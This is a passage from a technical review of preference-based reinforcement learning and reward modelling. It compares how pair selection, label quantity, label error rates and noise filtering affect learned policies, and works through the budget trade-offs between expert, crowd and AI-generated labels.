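Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined which pairs annotators receive. In their simplest task, a policy moves a point across a square towards a goal. They ran PEBBLE with two common selection rules. One chooses clips at random from past behaviour, and the other chooses pairs on which several reward models disagree. Both rules mostly selected clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels on those clips could make the reward model more accurate overall, but gave the policy little help with its next steps.

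A policy learned faster when researchers chose pairs only from its recent behaviour. The same held for simulated walking and running robots, which performed worse when 20% or 50% of the pairs came from their whole history. This is clear evidence that data collection was misdirected, but by the selection rule rather than by wrong labels.

Drawing pairs from recent behaviour also conflicts with the remedy for the padded summaries, where annotators needed to see outputs that the policy had almost stopped producing. Recent behaviour is the best source of pairs if the policy is improving, but it lacks the better option if early errors have sent the policy in the wrong direction. Hu and colleagues' results show that including older behaviour has a drawback, but not whether it is still worth including after a run of wrong labels.

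### Bad data or a model that has stopped learning

A policy can also fail to recover from a bad start even when the later data is good. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on the simulator's own reward, so labelling errors played no part. They collected 100 data points, updated the networks 100,000 times on them alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million more steps, the robot still hadn't recovered.

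In a second experiment, a robot trained with nine updates per step also performed poorly. A new, untrained copy given all the data from this failed run improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed run had therefore collected adequate data, but its networks had overfitted to early experience and could no longer learn from later data.

To remedy this, the researchers periodically reset some or all of the networks' layers while keeping the data. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one standard algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656. They also warn that an overfitted policy will collect worse data, making recovery even harder. That is plausible, but the data in the second experiment was good enough.

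When a reward model seems to have stopped improving, a developer can test why by training a fresh one on all the comparisons. If the fresh model does well, the old one had overfitted to early labels. If it makes the same mistakes, the problem is in the comparisons, and the developer needs different pairs or better labels.

Hejna and Sadigh use a similar reset. They first train a reward model on ten earlier robot tasks. On a new task, they return the model to these pre-trained weights after each round of feedback and refit it to all the comparisons collected so far. This generally worked better than continuing from the previous round's weights. The result doesn't prove that the continuing model had overfitted, because they had trained the initial weights specifically to adapt to new tasks in a few steps, and a model that continues from later weights loses that advantage.

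### The most informative pairs are often hard to judge

Query selection can make early errors worse. Most selection rules pick pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, and people often find those pairs hard to judge too.

A reward model's prediction can be close to 50% because the model has had too little training data or because people are split between the two outputs. Suppose a developer trains two reward models on the same comparisons. For one pair of outputs, the first model gives output A a 90% chance of winning and the second gives it 10%. For another pair, both models predict an even split. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so a rule that uses only the average treats them as equally useful to label. But the first pair is more useful, because its label helps show which model is right, whereas labelers would choose either output in the second pair about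 equally often.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a rule called information gain that separates these cases. The rule takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. The first pair scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits and the second scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the rule selects the first.

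No rule of this kind can find an error that all the models share. If early labels have led both models to predict that padded summaries win 90% of the time, the information gain from comparing a padded summary with a concise one is zero. The rule will then select other pairs, even though this comparison would correct the mistake. Choosing some pairs at random guards against this.

Hard pairs can still be worth labelling. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested ways of selecting pairs on a four-legged walking robot, using 2,000 comparisons and a teacher that declares a tie when two clips are similar. Selecting uncertain pairs led to more ties than random selection but produced better policies. Selecting only for variety did not improve on random selection. However, annotators who have to choose a winner would make many errors on hard pairs.

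A selection rule can also use too many labels on hard pairs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, simulated 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The better option in a hard pair wins only 51% to 52% of votes, so one such pair would need between 2,000 and 8,000 votes for the lead to reach twice its standard error. An easy pair would need fewer than 50. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule that always picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, concentrated on the hard pairs. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than random selection had, because many of the easy pairs had received too few labels.

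For each pair of options, Zhao and Jun's own rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap between them from the gap's margin of error. It then picks the pair with the largest result.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would choose pair A, although the better option there is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would choose pair C. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair B, where the winner is still in doubt and there is more uncertainty to remove than in pair C. In theory, their rule can need far fewer labels than the margin-of-error rule. Suppose there are 20 unrelated pairs, with a gap of 0.1 in one and a gap of 1 in the others. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the margin-of-error rule takes about 2,000 labels to settle them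 all, while Zhao and Jun's takes about 120.

### Active selection against random selection

On real preference data, Zhao and Jun found that the best rule for choosing which pairs to label changed as labels accumulated. They trained reward models on pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, adding 50 labels at a time. D-optimal design, a standard statistical method for reducing overall uncertainty, did well early but then improved little, which the researchers attribute to its not using the labels already collected. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later, presumably because its early estimates of the reward gaps between responses were unreliable. Zhao and Jun's own rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than both methods and random selection.

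In that experiment, the answers were fixed in advance and only the final layer of the reward model was trained. So a poor choice of pairs could waste labels, but it couldn't stop good answers from appearing later.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested ways of choosing which answer pairs to label over repeated cycles of data collection and training. In each cycle, language models with up to 7 billion parameters generated several answers to each prompt, an AI judge labelled some of the pairs, and the models learned from those labels by DPO. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied scores. It did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

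Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because all the answers come from the current model and are therefore relevant to it. But their selection rule may also explain the result. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had found in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* that choosing pairs with the largest gaps in DPO's implied scores was worse than choosing at random, while choosing those with the smallest gaps was better. So Oh and colleagues' result is weak evidence against methods that select small gaps.

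Yang and colleagues used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and a gold reward model in place of annotators. The Llama model wrote eight answers to each instruction, giving 28 possible pairs. Its own scores picked the better answer only about 55% of the time on pairs selected for small gaps, compared with 61% to 63% on pairs with large gaps. Correct labels on the small-gap pairs therefore taught the model more that it didn't already know. The researchers first labelled the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps. When they added the remaining 5,000, the model's win rate fell significantly.

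This is compatible with the finding by Melikidze and colleagues that pairs with large quality gaps are more useful, because the two studies measured different gaps. Melikidze and colleagues looked for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, while Yang and colleagues looked for pairs with a small difference in the scores implied by the policy. Those scores predicted quality poorly on the pairs they chose. A pair can meet both conditions if one answer is clearly better but the policy hasn't yet learned to favour it, and such a pair is also easy for people to judge. Yang and colleagues' gold reward model defined which answer was correct, so it made no errors even on very close pairs. Their results therefore probably overstate how useful human labels would be on those pairs.

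Active selection had a different benefit when Oh and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to be harmless. Random selection reduced the model's average accuracy on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The drop varied widely between runs, because random selection caused a collapse in only some of them. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

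For simulated robots, the value of active selection depends on how the reward model's uncertainty is estimated. Zhou and Biyik compared five estimation methods on 12 tasks, with 60 comparisons per task after a small starting set. A program supplied the labels and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. Choosing pairs by information gain significantly beat random selection for three of the five methods, and it helped most with an ensemble of separately trained reward models. Their own method learned well even from random pairs, so its gain was small and could have been due to chance.

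Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the reward models from the active methods, using a fixed set of recorded behaviour. All the policies did about equally well, although some reward models predicted preferences much better than others. When crowd workers supplied the labels, none of the five methods produced a reward model that fitted the preferences well. The researchers attribute this to disagreement between workers, which a better choice of pairs can't remove.

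### When to spend the budget

The experiments give only weak support for spending more of the feedback budget early, which seems sensible if early errors affect later data. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues kept the total number of comparisons fixed and changed when they collected them. One schedule began with twice as many comparisons per session as an even schedule and then reduced the number. Another began with half as many and then increased it. Neither improved much on the even schedule on most tasks. However, the teacher in this test made no mistakes, so extra early labels couldn't show any benefit from averaging out labeling errors.

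Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model. They split 30,000 instructions across three rounds, and in each round the gold reward model labelled pairs of answers from the latest policy. The table shows how often the final model's answers beat GPT-4's, according to the gold reward model and to GPT-4 itself.

| Instructions per round | Gold reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
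| 10,000 in each round | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

The researchers recommend collecting more labels in the early rounds, since the policy those rounds produce generates the later answers. Both judges ranked the schedule with a small first round last, but they disagreed about whether an even split or a large first round was best. All the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gold reward model was equally reliable in every round, so the test covers only the number of labels, not their quality.

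The knockout example shows why the best timing isn't obvious. Suppose a developer has 15 labels, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, to find the best of eight options. With three labels for each of the four first-round comparisons and one for each later comparison, the best option wins 38% of the time. With one label for each first-round comparison, three for each semi-final and five for the final, it wins 46% of the time. A wrong result in any round eliminates the best option, but later rounds have fewer comparisons, so an extra label there is more likely to go to a comparison that involves the best option.

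A training loop differs from a knockout because the policy creates new options as it learns. Better early labels can improve every later batch of outputs, which favours spending more of the label budget early. But the first outputs may be so poor that annotators can't tell which is better, as with the crashing landers. It then makes more sense to improve the policy by other means before buying many labels, as PEBBLE does by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states.

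More rounds don't necessarily repair an early bias. Later labels can correct random errors as long as annotators still see the better option, but systematic errors recur in each round if the same annotators supply the labels. In some of Oh and colleagues' runs, every round used new pairs from the latest policy, and the same small, fairly weak AI judge labelled them. According to that judge, the trained models beat their starting versions more than 90% of the time, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over ten percentage points. To find such an error, a developer needs some labels from a different source.

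## Budgets at which reliable feedback overtakes abundant feedback

Labels from a better source usually cost more. If every annotator's errors are random, the choice between better labels and more labels depends only on prices and error rates. If the cheaper labels are also biased, the choice depends on the feedback budget too.

### When all errors are random

Under the squared rule, a comparison from an annotator who errs 5% of the time is worth (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81, of an error-free comparison. At a 30% error rate, it is worth 0.16. The more accurate label is therefore worth up to 0.81/0.16, or about 5.1, times the price of the less accurate one.

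The size of the budget doesn't affect which labels are the better purchase. Suppose labels with 30% errors cost $1 and labels with 5% errors cost $4. For $1,000, the developer can buy 1,000 of the cheap labels, which are worth 160 error-free ones, or 250 of the accurate labels, which are worth about 200. For $100,000, all of these quantities are a hundred times larger, so the accurate labels are still the better purchase. If the accurate labels cost $6 each, they would be the worse purchase at every budget.

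The table shows how many times the cheaper annotator's price a more accurate annotator is worth.

| Error rate of the cheaper annotator | Alternative with 5% errors | Alternative with 10% errors | Alternative with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | – | – |
| 20% | 2.3 | 1.8 | – |
| 30% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 20 | 16 | 9 |

These prices should include the cost of preparing each pair. An annotator with a 5% error rate who charges $10 a label is too expensive if one with a 30% error rate charges $1. But if every pair requires a robot trial that costs $2, the full prices are $12 and $3. The more accurate annotator then costs four times as much instead of ten times, and is the better choice.

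### When the cheaper labels are biased

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much better concise answers are than padded ones, and can ask either experts or crowd workers. Let v_e be the variance of an estimate based on one expert label, and c_e the price of that label. With a budget of B, the developer can buy B/c_e expert labels, so the average of the resulting estimates has a mean squared error of v_e·c_e/B.

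Crowd workers have their own variance v_c and price c_c. They also share a bias b, so their mean squared error is b² + v_c·c_c/B. The two errors are equal at

B* = (v_e·c_e − v_c·c_c)/b²

This is the crossover budget. Below it, crowd labels give the better estimate, and above it, expert labels do.

As an example, suppose an expert label costs $10, a crowd label costs $1, and the scale is chosen so that v_e = 1. If crowd workers make random errors on 25% of labels and experts make none, the squared rule gives v_c = 4. Suppose also that the crowd's bias is 0.1, which would shift the share of votes on a close pair by about five percentage points. The crossover budget is then (10 − 4)/0.01, or $600.

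| Budget | Expert labels | Their squared error | Crowd labels | Their squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20 | 0.050 | 200 | 0.030 |
| $600 | 60 | 0.017 | 600 | 0.017 |
| $2,000 | 200 | 0.005 | 2,000 | 0.012 |
| $20,000 | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 20,000 | 0.0102 |

Without the bias, the crowd would be better value at every budget, because an expert label costs as much as ten crowd labels but is worth only four. The bias makes experts the better choice above $600. Between $2,000 and $20,000, the experts' error falls by a factor of ten, while the crowd's error hardly changes.

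The crossover is very sensitive to b. Halving the bias to 0.05 raises B* to $2,400, and doubling it to 0.2 lowers B* to $150. If v_e·c_e is smaller than v_c·c_c, the formula gives a negative B*, so experts are better value from the first dollar. If the experts are also biased, the square of their bias is subtracted from b². An expert bias of 0.05 would raise the crossover from $600 to $800, and if experts were as biased as the crowd, there would be no crossover.

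The reward model itself can also introduce bias. Even if no annotator is biased, the model's estimates can have a lasting error unless the developer corrects for how random errors distort reward gaps.

### What labels cost

Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from a leading AI model costs less than one cent. The price of human work stays roughly constant, while AI models get cheaper for the same performance.

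When a human label costs $1 and an AI label costs one cent, random errors alone could hardly justify paying people. An AI label with a 45% error rate is worth one hundredth as much as an error-free label, so even a human who never erred would be better value only if the AI model's error rate were above 45%. At these prices, the case for human labels depends mostly on bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI data is consistent but strongly biased.

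Suppose human labels cost $1 each and have a variance of 4 and no bias, while AI labels cost $0.01 each and have a variance of 1 and a bias of 0.1. Human labels then become the better choice above a budget of (4 × 1 − 1 × 0.01)/0.1², or $399, which buys 399 human labels or 39,900 AI labels. If human labels cost $10 each, the crossover budget rises to about $4,000, which still buys about 400 of them. When AI labels cost almost nothing, human labels are the better choice if the budget buys more of them than their variance divided by the square of the AI labels' bias.

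This fits Lambert's advice that newcomers should try AI feedback first and that larger operations will probably need to add human feedback. The advice reflects industry practice more than controlled experiments, and leading developers don't publish how they divide their budgets between AI and human feedback.

Human labels may also be hard to buy in small amounts. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, which would buy 50,000 to 500,000 labels at $1 to $10 each. Delivery takes about six weeks, and developers can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Discarding a fifth of all labels raises the price of each remaining label by 25%. If vendors won't take much smaller orders, a developer may have to spend far more than the crossover budget to get any human labels from them.

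### Simulated robots with random label errors

In their 2024 experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied both the number of comparisons and the error rate, using a scripted teacher that reversed labels at random. They trained policies with either PEBBLE or their own method, RIME, which adds a warm start and a label filter. The table shows RIME's results on the two-legged walking robot, ordered by the value of the labels under the squared rule.

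| Comparisons | Error rate | Value in error-free comparisons | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40 | 498 |
| 500 | 30% | 80 | 493 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 90 | 647 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 160 | 741 |
| 500 | 20% | 180 | 806 |
| 5,000 | 40% | 200 | 501 |
| 500 | 10% | 320 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 360 | 894 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 400 | 555 |

At error rates up to 35%, the return rises almost exactly in line with the value of the labels. This no longer holds at 40%, where ten times as many comparisons raise the return by only 57 points. By the squared rule, 10,000 comparisons at a 40% error rate should be slightly better than 500 at 10%, but they scored 555, compared with 909 for the smaller set.

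Because the teacher's errors were random, annotator bias can't explain this. The label filter may stop working because a reward model trained on 40% errors is too inaccurate to recognise wrong labels. The researchers examined the filter's settings on this robot with 1,000 comparisons and 30% errors, so those settings may also suit other conditions less well. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

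A running robot showed a similar limit. At a 40% error rate, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 10,000 raised its return from 247 to 393. At a 35% error rate, 1,000 comparisons were enough for a return of 404.

The next table shows how often a robot arm succeeded in pressing a button, with standard deviations across five runs.

| Comparisons | Error rate | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 93% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 |
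| 10,000 | 20% | 22% ± 15 | 92% ± 16 |
| 20,000 | 20% | 26% ± 36 | 93% ± 14 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 18% ± 25 | 39% ± 34 |
| 20,000 | 30% | 22% ± 14 | 80% ± 28 |

With PEBBLE, 10,000 comparisons at a 10% error rate led to 93% success, while 20,000 at 20% led to 26%. The squared rule rates the larger set slightly higher, so it badly underestimates the benefit of accurate labels with PEBBLE. With RIME, the same increase in error rate reduced success by only a few percentage points. A developer using PEBBLE could therefore gain more from changing the algorithm than from buying twice as many labels.

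The results at a 30% error rate favour quantity. Doubling the number of comparisons raised RIME's success rate from 39% to 80%. This roughly matches the squared rule, under which doubling the comparisons helps as much as cutting the error rate from 30% to 22%. Cutting the error rate to 20% without adding comparisons raised success to 92%.

On a harder task, in which the arm hammers a screw into a wall, more comparisons fully made up for a higher error rate. With 20,000 comparisons, RIME succeeded 47% of the time at a 10% error rate and 2% of the time at 30%. With 80,000 comparisons at a 30% error rate, it succeeded 59% of the time. Under the squared rule, 80,000 comparisons at a 30% error rate have the same value as 20,000 at 10%.

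All these averages are uncertain. The standard deviations for the hammering task were above 40 percentage points in the two better conditions, so the difference between 47% and 59% could be due to chance. RIME's improvement from 39% to 80% is about twice its standard error. PEBBLE's fall from 93% to 26% is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### More labels, better labels or better pairs

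*Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (Masti, Basciani and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of selected dataset sizes and error rates on a planning problem in which a program assigned COVID-19 patients from nine counties to 23 medical facilities. A simulated planner compared possible assignments, weighing their cost against an artificial score for how acceptable people would find them. The researchers reversed some of the planner's preferences, trained a model on all the comparisons, including the reversed ones, and used it to choose new assignments.

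The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 52, in which the model's assignment was better than the cheapest one by the planner's own criteria. Each figure is an average over seven runs.

| Comparisons | No errors | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 18.7 |
| 896 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 39.6 |
| 1,344 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 |

The smallest dataset with 10% errors did better than the largest with 20% or 30%. Under the squared rule, a dataset with 30% errors needs four times as many labels to match one with 10% errors, but the largest dataset is only three times the size of the smallest. Extra labels still helped a lot at 30% errors, where tripling them raised the score from 18.7 to 47.1.

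In the table, the model did worse at 20% errors than at 30% with 1,344 comparisons, which must be partly due to chance. Differences of about six scenarios can therefore arise by chance, and the advantage of the small, accurate dataset over the large one with 30% errors is smaller than that. Several scores are also close to the maximum of 52, which leaves little room for better labels to improve them.

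A developer can also get more from the same budget by choosing better pairs. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of clips in which a robot arm clearly moves and the two movements go in different directions, because they expected people to find such clips easier to compare. Their method also rewards the robot for behavior that it has rarely tried but that resembles the preferred clips.

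One study tested budgets of 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons on two tasks. On a task that involved locking a door, the study's method reached nearly 100% success with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Switching from labels with a 25% error rate to error-free labels reduces the number of comparisons needed by as much. With some of the other methods, more labels didn't always improve the policy.

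The scripted teacher in these tests made no errors, so the savings came from more informative pairs and better exploration. If the pairs are also easier for people to judge, the savings with human annotators could be larger. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong in a separate test, success fell sharply with both their method of choosing pairs and Hu and colleagues' method. Choosing better pairs didn't remove the need for accurate labels. These results are also averages over five runs.

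### When more AI rankings helped

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) found signs that more feedback from an imperfect AI judge can help. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, and GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can interpret images, ranked three camera images at a time by how far the task had progressed. The researchers compared one ranking per training round (182 in total) with four (728 in total).

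The Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image. With this formula, success rose from 49% to 74% when the number of rankings quadrupled. When the same rankings were each split into three ordinary comparisons instead, success rose from 55% to 83% with the same fourfold increase.

With one ranking per round, the five runs that used ordinary comparisons ended at 0%, 0%, 80%, 95% and 100%. With four rankings per round, the results were so close together that no run can have failed completely. Extra rankings may therefore have helped mainly by preventing failures. But because the runs with one ranking varied so widely, both average improvements are only about 1.2 times their standard errors and could be due to chance.

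On this task, the AI judge was accurate enough to replace the simulator's own reward, which led to 86% success. On two other tasks, closing a door and pressing a button, training on the simulator's reward led to 100% and 88% success, while the best results with AI feedback were 54% and 45%. Either the AI judge was biased on those tasks or the policy needed more rankings. Katkuri and colleagues varied the number of rankings per round only on the drawer task, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

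Longer rankings provide more comparisons per request, but the researchers had warned that they might include images that look too similar to put in order. A ranking of four images contains six comparisons, and a ranking of five contains ten. On the button task, going from four images to five reduced success from 45% to 7% when the researchers split the rankings into comparisons, and from 41% to 26% when they used the Plackett–Luce formula.

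### Evidence from language models

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ran more than 12,000 experiments on how the quantity and quality of labels affect reward models. Their paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, is the conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, which proposed comparing answers to different prompts. The experiments used answers from six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A gold reward model supplied the labels and made more mistakes on pairs of answers with closer scores.

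One set of experiments kept the number of labels at 40,000 and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. Another kept the annotator the same and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. Each reward model was tested by having it choose the best of 500 answers and measuring the gold reward of its choice.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models did better than classifiers, which look at one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison, when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, the classifiers lost less performance, and they improved more consistently as labels were added. Paying for accurate labels is therefore more worthwhile for a developer who uses a Bradley–Terry model than for one who uses a classifier.

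The researchers also found that many labels can help very little if the compared answers are too similar. When they trained reward models on comparisons between the two middle-ranked answers out of ten to the same prompt, the models often did no better than choosing an answer without a reward model. Comparing answers to different prompts helped substantially. Two randomly chosen answers to the same prompt differed in quality about as little as the middle-ranked pair, so the problem is likely to be common in practice.

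In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) measured a crossover directly. They trained a probe on 500 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. The probe is a very simple model that uses a language model's internal activations to predict which answer people would prefer. They used it to label 50,000 further pairs, trained a policy on those labels with DPO, and compared this policy with others trained directly on 500 to 5,000 of the dataset's original human labels.

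An AI judge compared the policies' answers to 500 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the policy trained on the probe's labels minus the percentage it lost.

| Language model | Against 500 human labels | Against 1,000 | Against 2,500 | Against 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
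| Llama 3.2, 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

The researchers place the crossover between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. With 500 prompts, differences of up to about seven points could be chance, so the two approaches were roughly level at 1,000 labels. At 2,500, human labels were clearly better for every model. If a human label costs $1, the probe made $500 worth of labels as effective as $1,000 worth or a little more.

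It isn't clear whether bias or random error limited the probe. Its labels matched the human ones 57% to 62% of the time. If its mistakes were random, the squared rule would make 50,000 of its labels worth between about 1,000 and 2,900 human labels, which is close to the observed crossover. But a probe gives similar answers to similar pairs, so its mistakes are probably systematic. If so, labelling another 50,000 pairs with it would add little. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by varying the number of pairs the probe labelled while keeping its training data the same.

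The crossover also depends on how the developer trains the policy. With IPO, a variant of DPO meant to reduce overfitting, the largest Qwen model trained on the probe's labels won about 85% of comparisons against one trained on all 50,000 human labels. This suggests that under IPO there may be no crossover within the dataset. But on two other datasets, IPO policies trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels for all five language models. Since random labels contain no information about preferences, the IPO results are weak evidence about the value of the probe's labels.

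With the smallest Qwen model, the policy trained with DPO on the probe's labels lost to the one trained on 50,000 human labels by 46 percentage points. A small change to DPO reduced this deficit to eight points. The change was label smoothing, the older remedy that Chowdhury and colleagues also tested. Galatolo and Beloucif used an AI judge for nearly all their tests, but in a small test with four human judges, the policy trained on the probe's labels also fell between those trained on random labels and on the full set of human labels.

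### Why the crossover changes from task to task

The same budget may be better spent on reliable labels for one task and on cheap labels for another, even if the annotators and their prices stay the same. The $600 crossover in the worked example is for a single quantity. If a reward model has to learn 100 unrelated quantities, the developer divides the budget evenly between them and the crowd has a bias of 0.1 on each, the crossover rises to $60,000. If the crowd is biased on only ten of them, its labels are better value for the other 90, and the crossover for the total error rises to $600,000.

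The choice between crowd and expert labels also depends on whether the developer needs to measure the gap between two answers or only to know which is better. Suppose the crowd's bias of 0.1 always works against the better answer. If the true gap is 0.3, crowd labels still favour the better answer by 0.2, and they are slightly more likely than expert labels to identify it at any budget, because the same money buys more of them. If the gap is 0.2, experts are the better choice at any budget. If it is 0.05, the bias makes crowd labels favour the wrong answer. The case for experts is therefore stronger when a dataset has many close pairs.

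The same AI annotator can be useful on one dataset and useless on another. When Galatolo and Beloucif had the largest Qwen model judge pairs of answers, it agreed with 90% of the labels in the Nectar dataset but only 47% in Anthropic's. Under the squared rule, each of its labels would be worth 0.64 of an original label on Nectar and nothing on Anthropic's dataset, though they would cost the same on both.

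A developer could try to calculate the crossover for a particular task, but this requires estimating the bias, which is expensive. In the worked example, detecting a bias of 0.1 at twice its standard error takes about 400 expert labels. These would cost $4,000, while experts become the better choice at any budget above $600. For unbiased experts, such a test always costs at least four times the crossover budget, because a smaller bias takes more labels to detect but also a larger budget to matter. Measuring the bias makes more sense if the developer can reuse the result on later projects with the same annotators and similar questions.

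## Combining a few reliable comparisons with many cheap ones

A developer can split the feedback budget between cheap labels that cover many pairs and a few reliable ones that help find or correct the mistakes. Dong and colleagues proved that some true labels are indispensable, which is a reason to include at least some reliable ones. But the cheap labels may add little, as with Galatolo and Beloucif's probe, which made 500 human labels about as useful as 1,000.

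### Filtering out implausible labels

The cheapest approach buys no reliable labels and uses the reward model itself to find the bad ones. RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, looks at each label's cross-entropy loss, which is high when the reward model considers the annotator's choice unlikely. RIME keeps labels with a low loss, reverses labels with a very high loss and ignores those in between. The cutoff for keeping a label is

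−ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels that the filter accepted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training.

The first two terms estimate the smallest loss that a wrong label can have. If a correct label never has a loss above ρ, the model gives it a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The wrong label for the same pair has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. The third term allows for correct labels that also have a high loss because the changing policy produces behaviour unfamiliar to the model.

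If ρ and s are both 0.5, the loss cutoff falls from 2.44 to 1.44. RIME therefore keeps any label with a predicted probability of at least 9% at first, and at least 24% by the end. It reverses a label only if the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning a predicted probability below 0.1%.

Ignoring doubtful labels and reversing implausible ones both contributed to the results. With a warm start and a 30% error rate, the two-legged walking robot's return was 693 with ignoring alone, 492 with reversing alone and 741 with the full filter. The button-pressing arm's success rates were 51%, 35% and 80%, in the same order.

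A simpler filter did nearly as well on the button task. It discards a fixed share of labels, those with the highest loss, and reached 74% without a warm start. However, the researchers capped the discarded share at 30%, the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. RIME brought no benefit on the simulated running robot, where its average return across five error rates was 602, compared with 605 for PEBBLE.

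### When errors follow a pattern

RIME filters labels using a reward model trained on those same labels. If errors are random, correct labels on similar pairs outnumber the wrong ones, so the wrong ones look implausible. But if errors follow a pattern, the reward model can learn it, and the wrong labels then look plausible.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME with scripted teachers whose errors depended on what the clips showed. The table gives the average return over five runs at a 30% error rate.

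| Labels that the teacher reversed | Two-legged walking robot | Running robot | Four-legged walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs that differ in the force applied at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs on which the reward model is most uncertain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips on which the reward model is uncertain | 369 | 295 | 156 |
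| Pairs on which the wrong label best fits the model's prediction | 550 | 408 | 85 |

Patterned errors did more damage than random ones on the running and four-legged robots, but not on the two-legged robot. The runs varied widely, so many of these differences could be due to chance, but the fall from 473 to 182 on the running robot is too large for that. The rise from 363 to 625 on the two-legged robot is probably real too, and Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can easily learn to recognise errors tied to joint forces.

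Errors on uncertain pairs are hard to filter by loss because, when the model predicts an even split, right and wrong labels both have a loss of 0.69. At a 40% error rate, this kind of error reduced the running robot's return to 2, compared with 309 for random errors.

This seems to conflict with Yu's finding that errors on near-ties did almost no harm, but the two tests measured closeness differently. Yu's near-ties were close according to the true reward, so mistakes about them mattered little. In Li and colleagues' test, the pairs were close according to the reward model, which can be uncertain about two clips that really differ a lot. The wrong labels were therefore on pairs from which the model still had much to learn.

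The researchers also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two of its variants, none of which has a filter. At least one of the three did better than RIME in 94% of settings on the running robot, 63% on the two-legged robot and 56% on the four-legged one. If all four methods were equally good, at least one of the others would beat RIME 75% of the time, so RIME did badly on the running robot and slightly better than the other methods on the other two robots. The variant that often did worst uses the reward model to label extra pairs, which probably multiplied the teacher's errors.

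AI annotators can make patterned errors too. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model that interprets images, judged pictures of a pole balancing on a cart and was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on similar images. Judging by the error rate alone, its labels would have seemed almost worthless. Yet a policy trained on them reached a return of −201, where values closer to zero are better, while the same rate of random errors led to −2,237. In a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm, three versions of the model were wrong 30% to 46% of the time, and none of the policies learned the task.

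### Correcting many labels with a small clean set

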